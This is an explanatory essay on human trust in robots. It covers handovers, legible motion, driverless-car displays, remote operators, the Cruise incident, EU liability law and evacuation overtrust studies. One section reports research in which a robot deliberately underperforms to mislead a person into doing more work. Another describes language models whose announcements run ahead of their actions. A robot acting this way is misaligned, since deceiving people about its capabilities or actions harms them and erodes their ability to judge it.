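When a robot hands an object to a person, letting go at the right moment is difficult to automate. Many robots release the object when they sense an upward pull, but a bump from below produces the same reading. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026), the robot tests the person's hold by moving the object slightly up and down while a sensor in its wrist measures the resistance. A hand closed around the object resists in both directions, while one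 that only touches the underside resists just the downward movement. The robot lets go once it estimates, at a 99% confidence level, that the person can support half the object's weight and can push either way with a force of 0.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a small egg.

This method worked in 97.5% of handovers in a test with 12 people and 30 rigid objects, and its success rate was over 30% higher than those of two common methods. One handover in forty failed, which might be acceptable for a plastic bottle but not for a knife. Li and colleagues point out that a strong sideways push can cause the robot to register friction as a firm grip.

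### Predictable and legible motion

Before a handover, the cook also has to work out what the robot is reaching for. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two easily confused properties. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it.

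Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot reaches straight for the left one. This movement is predictable, because anyone who knew the robot's goal would expect it. But someone who didn't know the goal might be unsure for the first half of the reach, because a reach for the right cup would start in much the same way. If the hand swings out to the left first, the movement is a little odd, but its goal is clear sooner.

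Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and the observer treats a path of cost $C$ as having a probability proportional to $e^{-C}$. Longer detours are possible but increasingly unlikely. When she has seen the hand move from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, she can use Bayes' rule to ask how well each goal $G$ explains the movement:

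$$P(G \mid \text{movement so far}) \propto P(G)\,\frac{e^{-(C_{\text{so far}} + V_G(Q))}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}$$

Here $P(G)$ is how likely she thought the goal was beforehand, and $V_G$ is the lowest possible cost of reaching it from a given point. The fraction compares the path the hand seems to be taking with the best path it could have taken to that goal. The cost so far is the same whichever cup the robot is reaching for, so it cancels out. If the cups are equally likely and equally far from the start, only the remaining costs matter.

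Suppose that the cups are 6 units apart, each is 10 units from the hand, and cost is simply distance. After the hand has moved 4 units along a curve to the left, it has 6.1 units to go to the left cup and 7.6 to the right. The observer's probability for the left cup is

$$\frac{e^{-6.1}}{e^{-6.1}+e^{-7.6}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5}} \approx 0.82$$

Other ways of starting the reach leave her less sure:

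| First 4 units of movement | Left to go to left cup | Left to go to right cup | Probability of left cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, between the cups | 6.3 | 6.3 | 50% |
| Straight towards the left cup | 6.0 | 7.1 | 75% |
| Curving out to the left | 6.1 | 7.6 | 82% |

If the hand finishes the curved reach in a straight line, it travels 10.1 units instead of 10. So the robot can make its goal noticeably clearer by moving 1% further.

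The starting distances matter when they differ. If the right cup had been 11 units away at first, the same remaining distances would give the left cup a probability of only 62%, because the hand would have moved 3.9 units closer to the left cup and 3.4 units closer to the right. The probability also depends on how strictly the observer expects efficient movement. Doubling all the costs in the original example makes detours seem much less likely and raises the probability from 82% to 95%.

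An observer needs to know a robot's goal early, while she can still move out of the way. The usual legibility score, described in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), therefore averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the beginning.

The calculation considers only the two cups, so the robot can keep improving its score by swinging further to the left. A real observer would start to wonder whether it was reaching for something else or had broken. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the robot could depart from the expected path. When they tested the movements on people with no experience of robots, more exaggeration made the goal clearer up to that limit. Beyond it, people became confused and significantly less confident about what the robot intended.

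Legible motion may also affect trust. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which legible motion improved people's trust, comfort and sense of safety. But a legible reach shows only where the robot's hand is going, not whether the robot will grip a cup properly or notice a person's fingers in the way.

### Crossing in front of a driverless car

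A pedestrian at the roadside has to make the same sort of inference, judging from how a car moves whether it will stop for her. She can also try to catch a driver's eye, but not if the car is driverless. Since the mid-2010s, researchers and car companies have proposed light bars, written messages, projected crossings and even robotic eyes as substitutes for eye contact. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications about these displays.

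Eye contact may matter less than it seems, because pedestrians get most of their information from the car's movement, such as whether it is slowing, stopping or edging forward. In early trials with a hidden driver, people read the apparently empty car in largely the same way. Movement is therefore the main replacement for eye contact. Tran and colleagues report broad agreement that movement is not enough in every situation, but researchers still disagree about whether cars need displays as well.

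A car can make it easier for a pedestrian to see that it will stop by braking earlier and more gently. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at 50 kilometres per hour and both will stop there, one braking at 2 metres per second squared and the other at 6. The first needs about 48 metres to stop and the second about 16, so the pedestrian sees the first car begin to slow more than two seconds earlier in its approach. The second car is just as safe if its brakes work, but during those two seconds she cannot tell from its movement whether it has detected her.

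Waymo has tried a display on the roof of its cars, Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself, and Baidu and Pony.ai in China rely mainly on the car's movement. Most reviews recommend that a display describe the car, for example with "Braking", and avoid instructions such as "Walk". An instruction meant for one pedestrian may be wrong for another.

Recent studies suggest that displays make people feel safer and cross sooner. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, put 40 people in a virtual street as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, and found that displays improved trust and perceived safety in all three roles. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, an online survey from 2025, asked 153 people what they would do when a fully driverless car approached. The number who said they would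 cross immediately rose from one without a display to 13 with one, and the share who would wait for the car to stop fell from 41% to 30%.

A display that makes people cross sooner is helpful only if the road is clear. Most experiments involve a single car, but in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual street with driverless cars in more than one lane. With no displays, people waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing. When only the car in the first lane had a display, the wait fell to 8.9 seconds if the display described the car and 7.6 seconds if it gave an instruction. When cars in both lanes had displays, people waited longer than with none, between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds.

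Displays also misled some people, mainly when a car in one lane showed that it was giving way while a car in the other lane kept going. Instructions such as "Walk" caused more of these mistakes than descriptions such as "Braking", probably because "Walk" sounds like advice about the whole road, while "Braking" is plainly about one car. Participants still rated instructions as more useful and more satisfying.

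Ye and colleagues measured these mistakes by how long pedestrians looked at and waited for the dangerous car, not by collisions. They counted a pedestrian as misled if she spent less time doing this than people did when the other car had no display. Their participants were all between 20 and 28, and most worked or studied in transport. Tran and colleagues warn that virtual reality studies tend to clearly favour displays, while tests with physical prototypes give more mixed results. A pedestrian in a headset knows that the car can't hurt her, so she may be quicker to believe a display.

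### Promises from a robot

Words can express a commitment that a gesture can't. When a climber's partner says "I've got you", he tells her that he is holding the rope and also gives her his word. People do not like to break their word, so a promise is some evidence of what they will do even when nobody can enforce it.

Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, tested whether a robot's promise has the same effect. They had 162 people play a trust game with one of three partners. One was FACE, a humanoid robot that has realistic skin and looks like a woman. Another was an actress who wore the robot's wig and clothes and kept her face still. The third was a box with a light and a loudspeaker. All three used the actress's voice.

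The participant could end the game, and both players would get 5 euros. If she stayed in, the partner could keep 14 euros and leave her with nothing, or take 10 and roll a die that gave her 12 euros five times out of six. A roll was worth 10 euros to her on average, so she could expect at least 5 euros from staying in if she thought the partner was at least 50% likely to roll. Before she chose, the partner spoke to her. Half of the messages contained a promise, such as "Choose In and I will Roll. You have my word." The others were remarks such as "Good luck!"

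This table shows how many participants stayed in. The last two columns cover only those who gave their partner an average or higher score for seeming human.

| Partner | No promise | Promise | No promise, seemed human | Promise, seemed human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 76% | 84% | 85% (of 13) | 100% (of 10) |
| Actress | 54% | 68% | 53% (of 15) | 86% (of 14) |
| Box | 74% | 79% | 80% (of 10) | 79% (of 14) |

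The promise made no significant difference for any of the partners when all participants were included. It had a clear effect only among people who found the actress human. In the equivalent group for the robot, 10 out of 10 people stayed in after a promise and 11 out of 13 did without one, so the difference depends on two people. Cominelli and colleagues conclude that a promise raises trust in a robot that seems very human, but their evidence for this is weak. They did not register their hypotheses in advance, and participants rated how human their partner seemed only after playing, so having decided to trust the robot may have inclined them to see it as more human.

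Even a person's promise had little effect overall, so this experiment is a poor test of whether a robot's promise works as well. The person's promise may have had little effect because the actress kept a blank expression. Participants trusted her less than the robot (60% stayed in with her, against 80% with the robot), and Cominelli and colleagues acknowledge that they had made her seem less human than usual. Participants could also gain at most 7 euros by trusting.

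How the robot chose may be more revealing than what the participants chose. Its software kept a numerical "mood" that changed with how the participant behaved. After the participant had left the room, the robot rolled the die if the mood was positive, kept the money if it was negative, and chose at random if it was neutral. The experimenters had assigned the robot's recorded promise, which played no part in this rule. The actress also read assigned lines, but she knew what she had promised and could feel bound by it.

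### Fluent speech and clumsy hands

Language models have made robots much better at answering questions, describing what they see and explaining their plans. But engineers often leave movement to a separate trained controller, which the language model only supervises.

In a robot like this, the language model might generate "I've got it, you can let go" because people usually say that at this point in a handover, even if the controller is still closing the gripper. The sentence is informative only if engineers have made it depend on the gripper's sensors. A person's brain controls both speech and grip, and he can feel whether he has hold of the pan before he speaks, though people sometimes speak too soon as well.

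Speaking well is also weak evidence of a robot's physical skill. The models that failed to leave any laundry in Artificial Analysis' simulated washing machine could surely have described how to load it. A person who clearly explains how to catch a fall has usually done it, or at least knows that he hasn't, but a language model can learn the explanation from text without practising the movement.

A correct statement may also come too early. GPT-6-Astra was right to decide to turn off the burner in the simulated kitchen, but the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after that decision. If a real robot had announced the decision aloud, someone might have reached across the stove during that time. These tests measured what the models did but did not compare it with what they said, so they are only indirect evidence of how often a robot's words would mislead people.

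People do not seem to trust a robot completely just because it is expressive. At a live demonstration in *ExpressMM* (2026), observers watched a robot use speech and gestures while it worked with someone. They were largely neutral about comfort and safety, and had reservations about trusting it to hold objects safely.

It is better to take the signal from the system that controls the movement. Ortenzi and colleagues describe a robot that showed people where it planned to grip the object they were handing over, which substantially improved their experience. The robot could still fumble the grip, but the display came from its actual plan, so it could not show one that other software had made up.

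### When movement is misleading

A robot can mislead people by how it moves, even though movement seems more trustworthy than words because the robot has to do something to produce it. The same reasoning that makes motion legible makes this possible. An observer who assumes that the robot is pursuing its goal efficiently will draw the wrong conclusion if it is moving to influence her.

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* gives the example of a person and a robot setting a table. In each of two rounds, either the person or the robot, but not both, can fetch up to two plates. Each plate on the table adds 1 to both their rewards, but carrying $u$ plates subtracts $\theta u^2$ from the carrier's reward, where $\theta$ is how heavily effort counts for that carrier. The robot's $\theta$ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. The person does not know the robot's $\theta$.

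Carrying two plates is worth $2 - 4\theta$ and carrying one is worth $1 - \theta$, so a robot that does what is best for itself will carry two whenever $\theta$ is below 1/3. This robot should therefore bring two plates in both rounds, which leaves the person nothing to carry. If it brings only one in the first round, a trusting person concludes that its $\theta$ is above 1/3 and that carrying plates is hard for it. She then fetches two in the second round, and the robot carries none.

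| | Plates from robot | Plates from person | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does not exploit her trust | 4 | 0 | 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot exploits her trust | 1 | 2 | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 and the person loses 2, although no engineer has programmed the robot to deceive her.

The researchers then tried a similar strategy on 10 volunteers, who used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pendulum on a screen. One version of the robot always pushed the pendulum towards upright. The other began by pushing it off balance so that the person would take over. Both versions aimed to keep the pendulum upright, but the second also gained from getting the person more involved.

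The volunteers did more of the work with the second robot, and the pendulum spent less time upright. They rated on a seven-point scale whether each robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright, giving the first an average of 5.6 and the second 3.45. They had misread the second robot without knowing it, as there was no significant difference in how well they felt they understood the two robots.

That pendulum could not hurt anyone, but the same strategy could cause an injury with a heavy load. If a robot lets its end of a wardrobe dip to get the person on the stairs to take more of the weight, she may reasonably conclude that the robot is struggling and try to keep the wardrobe from falling.

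Being suspicious does not always help. In the plate example, a person who knows that the robot may be bluffing can resist if she starts with good reason to believe that it can carry plates easily, and the robot then brings all four. But if she starts with little idea of how hard it is for the robot to carry plates, it can still bring one and leave her to fetch two, even though she knows that it might be misleading her.

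## Who is being trusted when other people control the robot?

The robot that leaves a person to go and fetch the plates is pursuing an objective that somebody gave it, and someone standing next to a robot may be depending on dozens of people she will never meet. A climber's partner is also influenced by other people, such as the friend who taught him to belay, but he decides for himself whether to brake.

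### The people behind one movement

Suppose a visitor sits in a friend's kitchen while a household robot reaches past her head to put a glass on a shelf. Whether the arm hits her depends on several people's choices, most of them made long before she arrived.

| Who | What they can change | What they probably want | What the visitor can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The arm's strength and top speed, and what the software counts as success | A robot that works and passes its tests | Very little |
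| Trainer | The examples from which the robot learned how to reach around people | Good results on whatever the firm measures | Almost nothing |
| Manufacturer | Parts, testing, warnings and price | Sales, without recalls or lawsuits | The brand, and any recalls if she looks them up |
| Owner | Which jobs the robot does, when and where | A tidy kitchen and unhurt guests | She can ask him |
| Remote operator | The movement itself, as it happens | To finish the job and stay employed | Only what the robot or the owner shows her |
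| Whoever issues updates | Any of the software, possibly overnight | Fewer faults and more features | Usually nothing, since the robot looks the same |
| Intruder | Perhaps anything the software controls | Unknown, and possibly harm | Nothing until something goes wrong |

Nobody on this list, except perhaps the intruder, wants the arm to hit her, but their aims differ from hers in smaller ways. If the firm judges its trainers by how quickly the robot clears a table, they have a reason to favour the shorter path, which passes closer to her head. She also depends on whoever protects the robot's systems, because a security breach could let an outsider watch through its cameras or move its arms.

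When safety depends on a long chain of people, each one must be very reliable. If seven people or teams all have to do their part, and each succeeds 99.9% of the time independently of the others, all seven succeed 0.999⁷ ≈ 99.3% of the time. At 99.8% each, that drops to 98.6%, below the 99% that the climber needed from one partner. Real chains can do better because some people check others' work and because a good brake can prevent harm when the plan is bad.

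### Remote staff for driverless cars

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run driverless vehicles what their remote staff do. Most replied that these people give advice and never drive. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that remote staff at Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, can suggest how to handle situations such as an unusual road closure. The truck's software acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so, and the truck pulls over if nobody answers.

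Waymo's reply describes a similar system. When the software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question to a pool of agents in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The agents answer within seconds, but the car usually resolves the question itself before then. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to get it out of a traffic lane. At the time of the reply, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

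Tesla allows more, saying in its reply that its remote staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla did not disclose the delay in its own system.

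Some of these remote drivers have crashed. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) lists three cases in which a Tesla got stuck and a person took over from elsewhere. One car drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, another hit a construction barricade at 9, and the third hit a tree stump at 2. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that the cars in the two faster crashes had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. Crash reports leave out rescues that went well, so they can't show how often remote driving goes wrong.

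Working that out requires knowing how often remote staff step in, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. If each agent helps one car at a time, they can help at most 2.3% of the fleet at once, so they can't be secretly driving the fleet. The share of cars on the road getting help could be higher, because some of the fleet is parked. In November 2023, the chief executive of Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its robotaxi service, said its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

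Markey also asked for a description of every crash or near miss in which remote staff had played a part. Waymo called this information confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its reply, although two of its three remote-driving crashes had already happened. The public learned about those two in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its crash reports.

### Home robots with human operators

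In October 2025 the Californian company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a price of $20,000 and first deliveries in 2026. If the robot hasn't learned a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely.

1X's descriptions of its robot NEO don't make clear how much of the work people would do. The company advertises that NEO "works autonomously by default", but its founder, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that remote operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Both could be true if owners mostly ask for chores that the robot doesn't know. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal journalist tried it.

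1X lets owners decide in an app when an operator may take over the robot and what the operator may do. Owners can also blur people in the video or put parts of the home off limits. The robot's ears light up blue when an operator takes control, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

A visitor has less protection than the owner, because she has not agreed to anything and may not know what the robot's blue ears mean. The operator might not be a 1X employee. 1X advertises that owners can pilot the robot remotely, so a babysitter could be working next to a machine that the children's father is steering from his office. Even a visitor who understands the blue light knows only that a person is in control, not how skilled that person is or how well they can see her.

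A limit on what the robot can do would protect her no matter who controls it. NEO is soft and weighs 30 kilograms, though 1X says it can lift 68. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the chief executive says it does not pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp. That would rule out passing a cook a knife, if the rule applies to the operators as well as the software.

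A remote operator can also make the robot safer. A person watching through its cameras may realise that a toddler is about to run under its arm, which the software might never have been trained to predict.

### Following orders and refusing them

Employees and soldiers also serve other people's aims. A bus driver follows someone else's timetable, but he can refuse to take out a bus with bad brakes, or warn his passengers about them. If he drives it anyway and someone dies, a court can hold both him and his employer responsible. Soldiers have less freedom, but under the statute of the International Criminal Court they cannot excuse a war crime by citing a manifestly unlawful order.

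People often don't use this freedom to refuse. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants followed an experimenter's instructions up to the highest setting on a machine that they believed was giving another man electric shocks. So a person's ability to refuse is only modest reassurance to whoever would get hurt.

Engineers can build a robot to refuse in the limited sense that its software rejects some commands. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz described one method in 2015. Before their robot follows an instruction, it checks whether it has the knowledge and current ability to do the task, whether its role obliges it to obey this speaker, and whether the action would break a rule. In a demonstration, a small humanoid robot refused to walk off the edge of a table. It walked off once the man giving the instructions promised to catch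 it, although it had no way of judging whether he would.

Driverless cars already reject some advice. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a car that delayed following an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This works when the car can detect the danger itself, but is much less useful when the car has requested help because it can't.

That seems to have happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The US transport safety investigator's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers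 also passed the bus illegally.

Markey's office sees the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice, and also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence. The doubt is reasonable, but the licence was probably not the problem, because the agent was in Michigan and the staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines.

The car's power to refuse may protect people less than it appears to. If, for example, agents give a dangerous answer to one request in 100 and the car catches nine out of ten of these, it follows dangerous advice in one request in 1,000. But the car asks mainly when it is unsure, so it may be unusually bad at spotting a wrong answer. If it catches only one in ten, it follows dangerous advice in nine requests in 1,000.

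The people who write a robot's rules decide what it can refuse, and others may want different rules. A cook wants a robot that will hand her a knife, while the parent of a small child may want one that never will. The right default rule also depends on the task. Most machines should stop whenever anyone tells them to, but a robot holding a climber's rope should not let go just because someone at the foot of the cliff shouts "release".

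Remote operators are employees, so a company can hold them responsible. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, and Tesla may dismiss an operator for working while drowsy. These penalties give staff who would not be hurt in a crash a personal reason to be careful, but they can also give them a reason to hide mistakes or tiredness. Aurora, whose remote staff work 12-hour shifts, promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue. An operator can also object to an unsafe practice or quit over it, which a robot does only if someone has programmed an equivalent.

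### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

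Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, relying on it to show what had happened. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists and a written report to the federal road safety agency.

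California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month.

The crash revealed a serious fault in the software, which could not detect that a person was under the car. The company's silence damaged trust in another way, because outsiders rely on firms to report their own failures. A single failure among the rope-holding robots' 30,000 catches would raise the upper bound on their failure rate from 0.01% (3/30,000) to about 0.016% (about 4.7/30,000). People could correct the figure if they were sure that a firm had hidden exactly one failure, but when they discover one, they don't know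 how many others there are.

The other difference between a car and its maker is that a fault in the car may be easy to fix. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and updated their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash, but the update could not restore confidence in what Cruise told regulators.

Secrecy can also make people trust a firm too little. Electrek had criticised Tesla for redacting its crash descriptions. When Electrek was able to read them, it found that other drivers had caused most of the crashes.

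Deciding what a car should do after hitting someone partly means deciding when to involve a person. In a more recent case in Santa Monica, which the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, whereas Cruise's car had started moving again on its own.

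### Trust in institutions

Structural trust is trust in the laws, firms, norms and institutions behind a person or a robot. Bus passengers show it when they count on the examiner who licensed the driver and the company that employs the driver. It matters more with robots, because the person at risk can't talk to whoever trained the robot or see whether its remote operator is awake.

In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue that research on social robots almost entirely ignores trust in institutions. Sociologists have long studied how people trust governments, health services and science as well as one another. Roboticists have mostly borrowed the model of two people who trust each other and replaced one of them with a robot. Wacquez and colleagues object that institutions design, build and deploy robots, and that how much people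 trust those institutions depends partly on their social and professional group.

The objection applies to many experiments. Xie and colleagues' drone game and Cominelli and colleagues' study of promises both measured trust in a partner, not in whoever had built it. If two people respond differently to the same robot in such a study, researchers may attribute the difference to personality when one of them distrusts large technology firms. The objection applies less to the wider literature. Lee and See included the designers' purpose among the grounds for trusting automation, and Razin and Feigh allowed a self-driving car's payoffs to belong to its manufacturer or insurer. But neither pair measured how much people trust a particular firm.

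Wacquez and colleagues also draw on Luhmann's view that trust in systems helps people learn to trust each other. This might also work with robots. Someone who has watched a regulator investigate accidents and publish the results has a reason to try an unfamiliar driverless car, and her own journeys then give her further evidence. If people expect regulators to cover for companies, they may not use the car, even if its safety record is the same.

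Institutions deserve this trust only if they do their jobs. Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance, so each company sets its own limits on delays and its own requirements for staff qualifications. In 2025, Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme, including several days at one of its centres, which is better evidence than Waymo's word. But the auditors compared Waymo's practices with guidance written by an industry consortium, so the audit cannot show whether that guidance is strict enough.

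### How liability gives people a stake

A robot loses nothing when it injures someone, but its manufacturer may legally have to pay compensation. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. An injured person needs to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless.

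Several of the new rules apply to the people behind the visitor's glass:

- Software now explicitly counts as a product, so a separate firm that supplied the robot's software can be liable as well as the robot's manufacturer.
- A manufacturer that still controls a product after selling it can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update that safety requires.
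- Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale.
- If an intruder exploits a security weakness that made the robot defective, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the injured person by blaming the intruder.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. It can also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

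These rules matter because a company's financial stake in safety depends on how often injured people can win their claims. Suppose a software change saves a robotaxi company €0.01 per trip but adds a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone, for which a court would award €10 million. If every claim succeeds, the expected cost is €0.10 per trip, ten times the saving. If only one claim in twenty succeeds because families can't show what the software did, the expected cost falls to €0.005 and the change becomes profitable. The company breaks even when one claim in ten succeeds. At 400,000 trips a week, roughly what Waymo reported in February 2026, the change would save about €208,000 a year and kill someone about once every five years.

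Liability is still an imperfect substitute for caring whether people get hurt. Insurance spreads the cost, and a start-up may go bankrupt before it pays. In most EU countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could be an important defence for behaviour the robot has learned. The directive covers only defective products, so if a remote operator carelessly steers a robot that has no defect into the visitor, the visitor would normally have to rely on national negligence law, under which employers usually pay for their employees' mistakes.

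The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) aims to prevent injuries. It applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text) and covers factory robots but not road cars. Manufacturers must design control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious interference. If a machine's behaviour can change as it learns, its control system must keep it within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Whenever anyone installs safety software on the machine, it must keep a record of that software for five years. Authorities can ask to see this record, but the regulation doesn't give that right to a worker standing beside the robot, so she has to trust the authorities to check it.

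### Is trust in a robot only trust in people?

If people build the robot, set its aims and pay for its mistakes, then perhaps "I trust this car" is just short for "I trust the company that runs it". This view explains why the news about Cruise mattered even to someone who had never had a bad journey in one of its cars. It also means that questions about motive are about the company, which can be greedy or honest in a way that the car probably can't.

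The view works best for a simple machine. If a lift drops because an engineer specified too thin a cable, the fault follows directly from the engineer's choice. A robot that learns from examples can make a movement that nobody chose and that its trainers would not have predicted. They selected the examples and the measure of success, but they may not know why the robot reaches to the left of a seated person rather than the right.

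Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a company's cars may not behave as the company intends. In December 2025, Waymo told regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after some had passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district reported further incidents on 12 and 14 January. The agent's wrong answer contributed to the first of these, so that one was not purely a software failure. Still, a parent who was certain that Waymo wanted its cars to stop could have good reason to keep her child away from them.

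This parent doubts Waymo's ability, not its motives, so someone could argue that her distrust of the robot is still only distrust of people. But judging the company's general ability isn't enough, because one version of its software may be much safer around buses than another from the same engineers. Similarly, a good trainer is some evidence that a dog is safe, but a sensible visitor also wants to know whether the dog bites.

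It therefore seems best to treat the robot's behaviour as a separate object of trust, at least in the sense that people have to judge its reliability separately, whether or not the robot has motives. The two European laws take a similar approach, since both treat a machine's ability to learn as a source of danger in its own right while holding people responsible for the results. A person who distrusts a firm can still have good reason to rely on its robot if independent testers have compiled the robot's record and nobody has changed the software since. That reason lasts only until the next update, when she again depends on the people who wrote it.

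## How do people behave when a robot could hurt them?

Someone who opens a door onto a smoky corridor and finds a robot pointing to an exit has only a few seconds to decide whether to rely on it, less time than someone who can read its test record beforehand. Researchers can't ethically put people in a real fire, so they have staged emergencies, simulated them on screens, and measured how people move when a real robot comes close to them.

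### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known of these experiments took place at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Paul Robinette and colleagues reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), and the university's research institute, GTRI, described the procedure in *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, without telling them the study's real purpose. Each volunteer followed a wheeled robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. Sometimes the robot went straight there, and sometimes it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

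While the volunteer completed a survey and read a magazine article in the conference room, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When she opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke with its lights on and its arms pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. She could also leave the building by the door she had come in through, which had exit signs.

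All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot. It had guided half of them badly only minutes earlier, and the researchers had expected those people to ignore it.

The other 16 volunteers took part in follow-up runs with worse failures. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another version, the robot responded to the emergency by pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Gizmodo reported that, of the six people in that version, two squeezed past a couch into the dark room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

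In a radio interview, WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette counted 37 of the 42 volunteers as following the robot, two as standing by it and three as going to the front door. On those figures, nine of the ten people in the remaining follow-up runs followed it too. (A later article by Wagner and colleagues has one more person staying with the robot.)

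However, the groups were small, and only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot go wrong. All 13 followed it, but by the formula for clean records, that result is compatible with as many as 21% of people refusing to follow such a robot.

### Why did they follow it?

Robinette and colleagues considered several explanations that have little to do with trust, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Participants may have known that they were in no real danger. They may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to do so to complete the experiment. Most were also young, and may have been more willing than older people to trust technology. The researchers also suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure, according to GTRI.

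Wagner and colleagues returned to the question in 2018. Perhaps participants did not think the robot's earlier wandering was any guide to how it would behave in a fire, although most had noticed the mistake. This seems fairly reasonable, since the robot took a silly route but did reach the conference room. Several participants dismissed the smoke as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled it but did not feel in immediate danger. Many did not notice the exit sign because they were watching almost nothing but the robot.

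Wagner and colleagues concede that the situation may not meet their own conditions for trust if participants did not realise they had a choice. When asked whether they had trusted the robot, 81% of participants said that following it meant they had. The researchers suspect that participants inferred their answer from what they had just done, so the figure is poor evidence of what they felt in the corridor.

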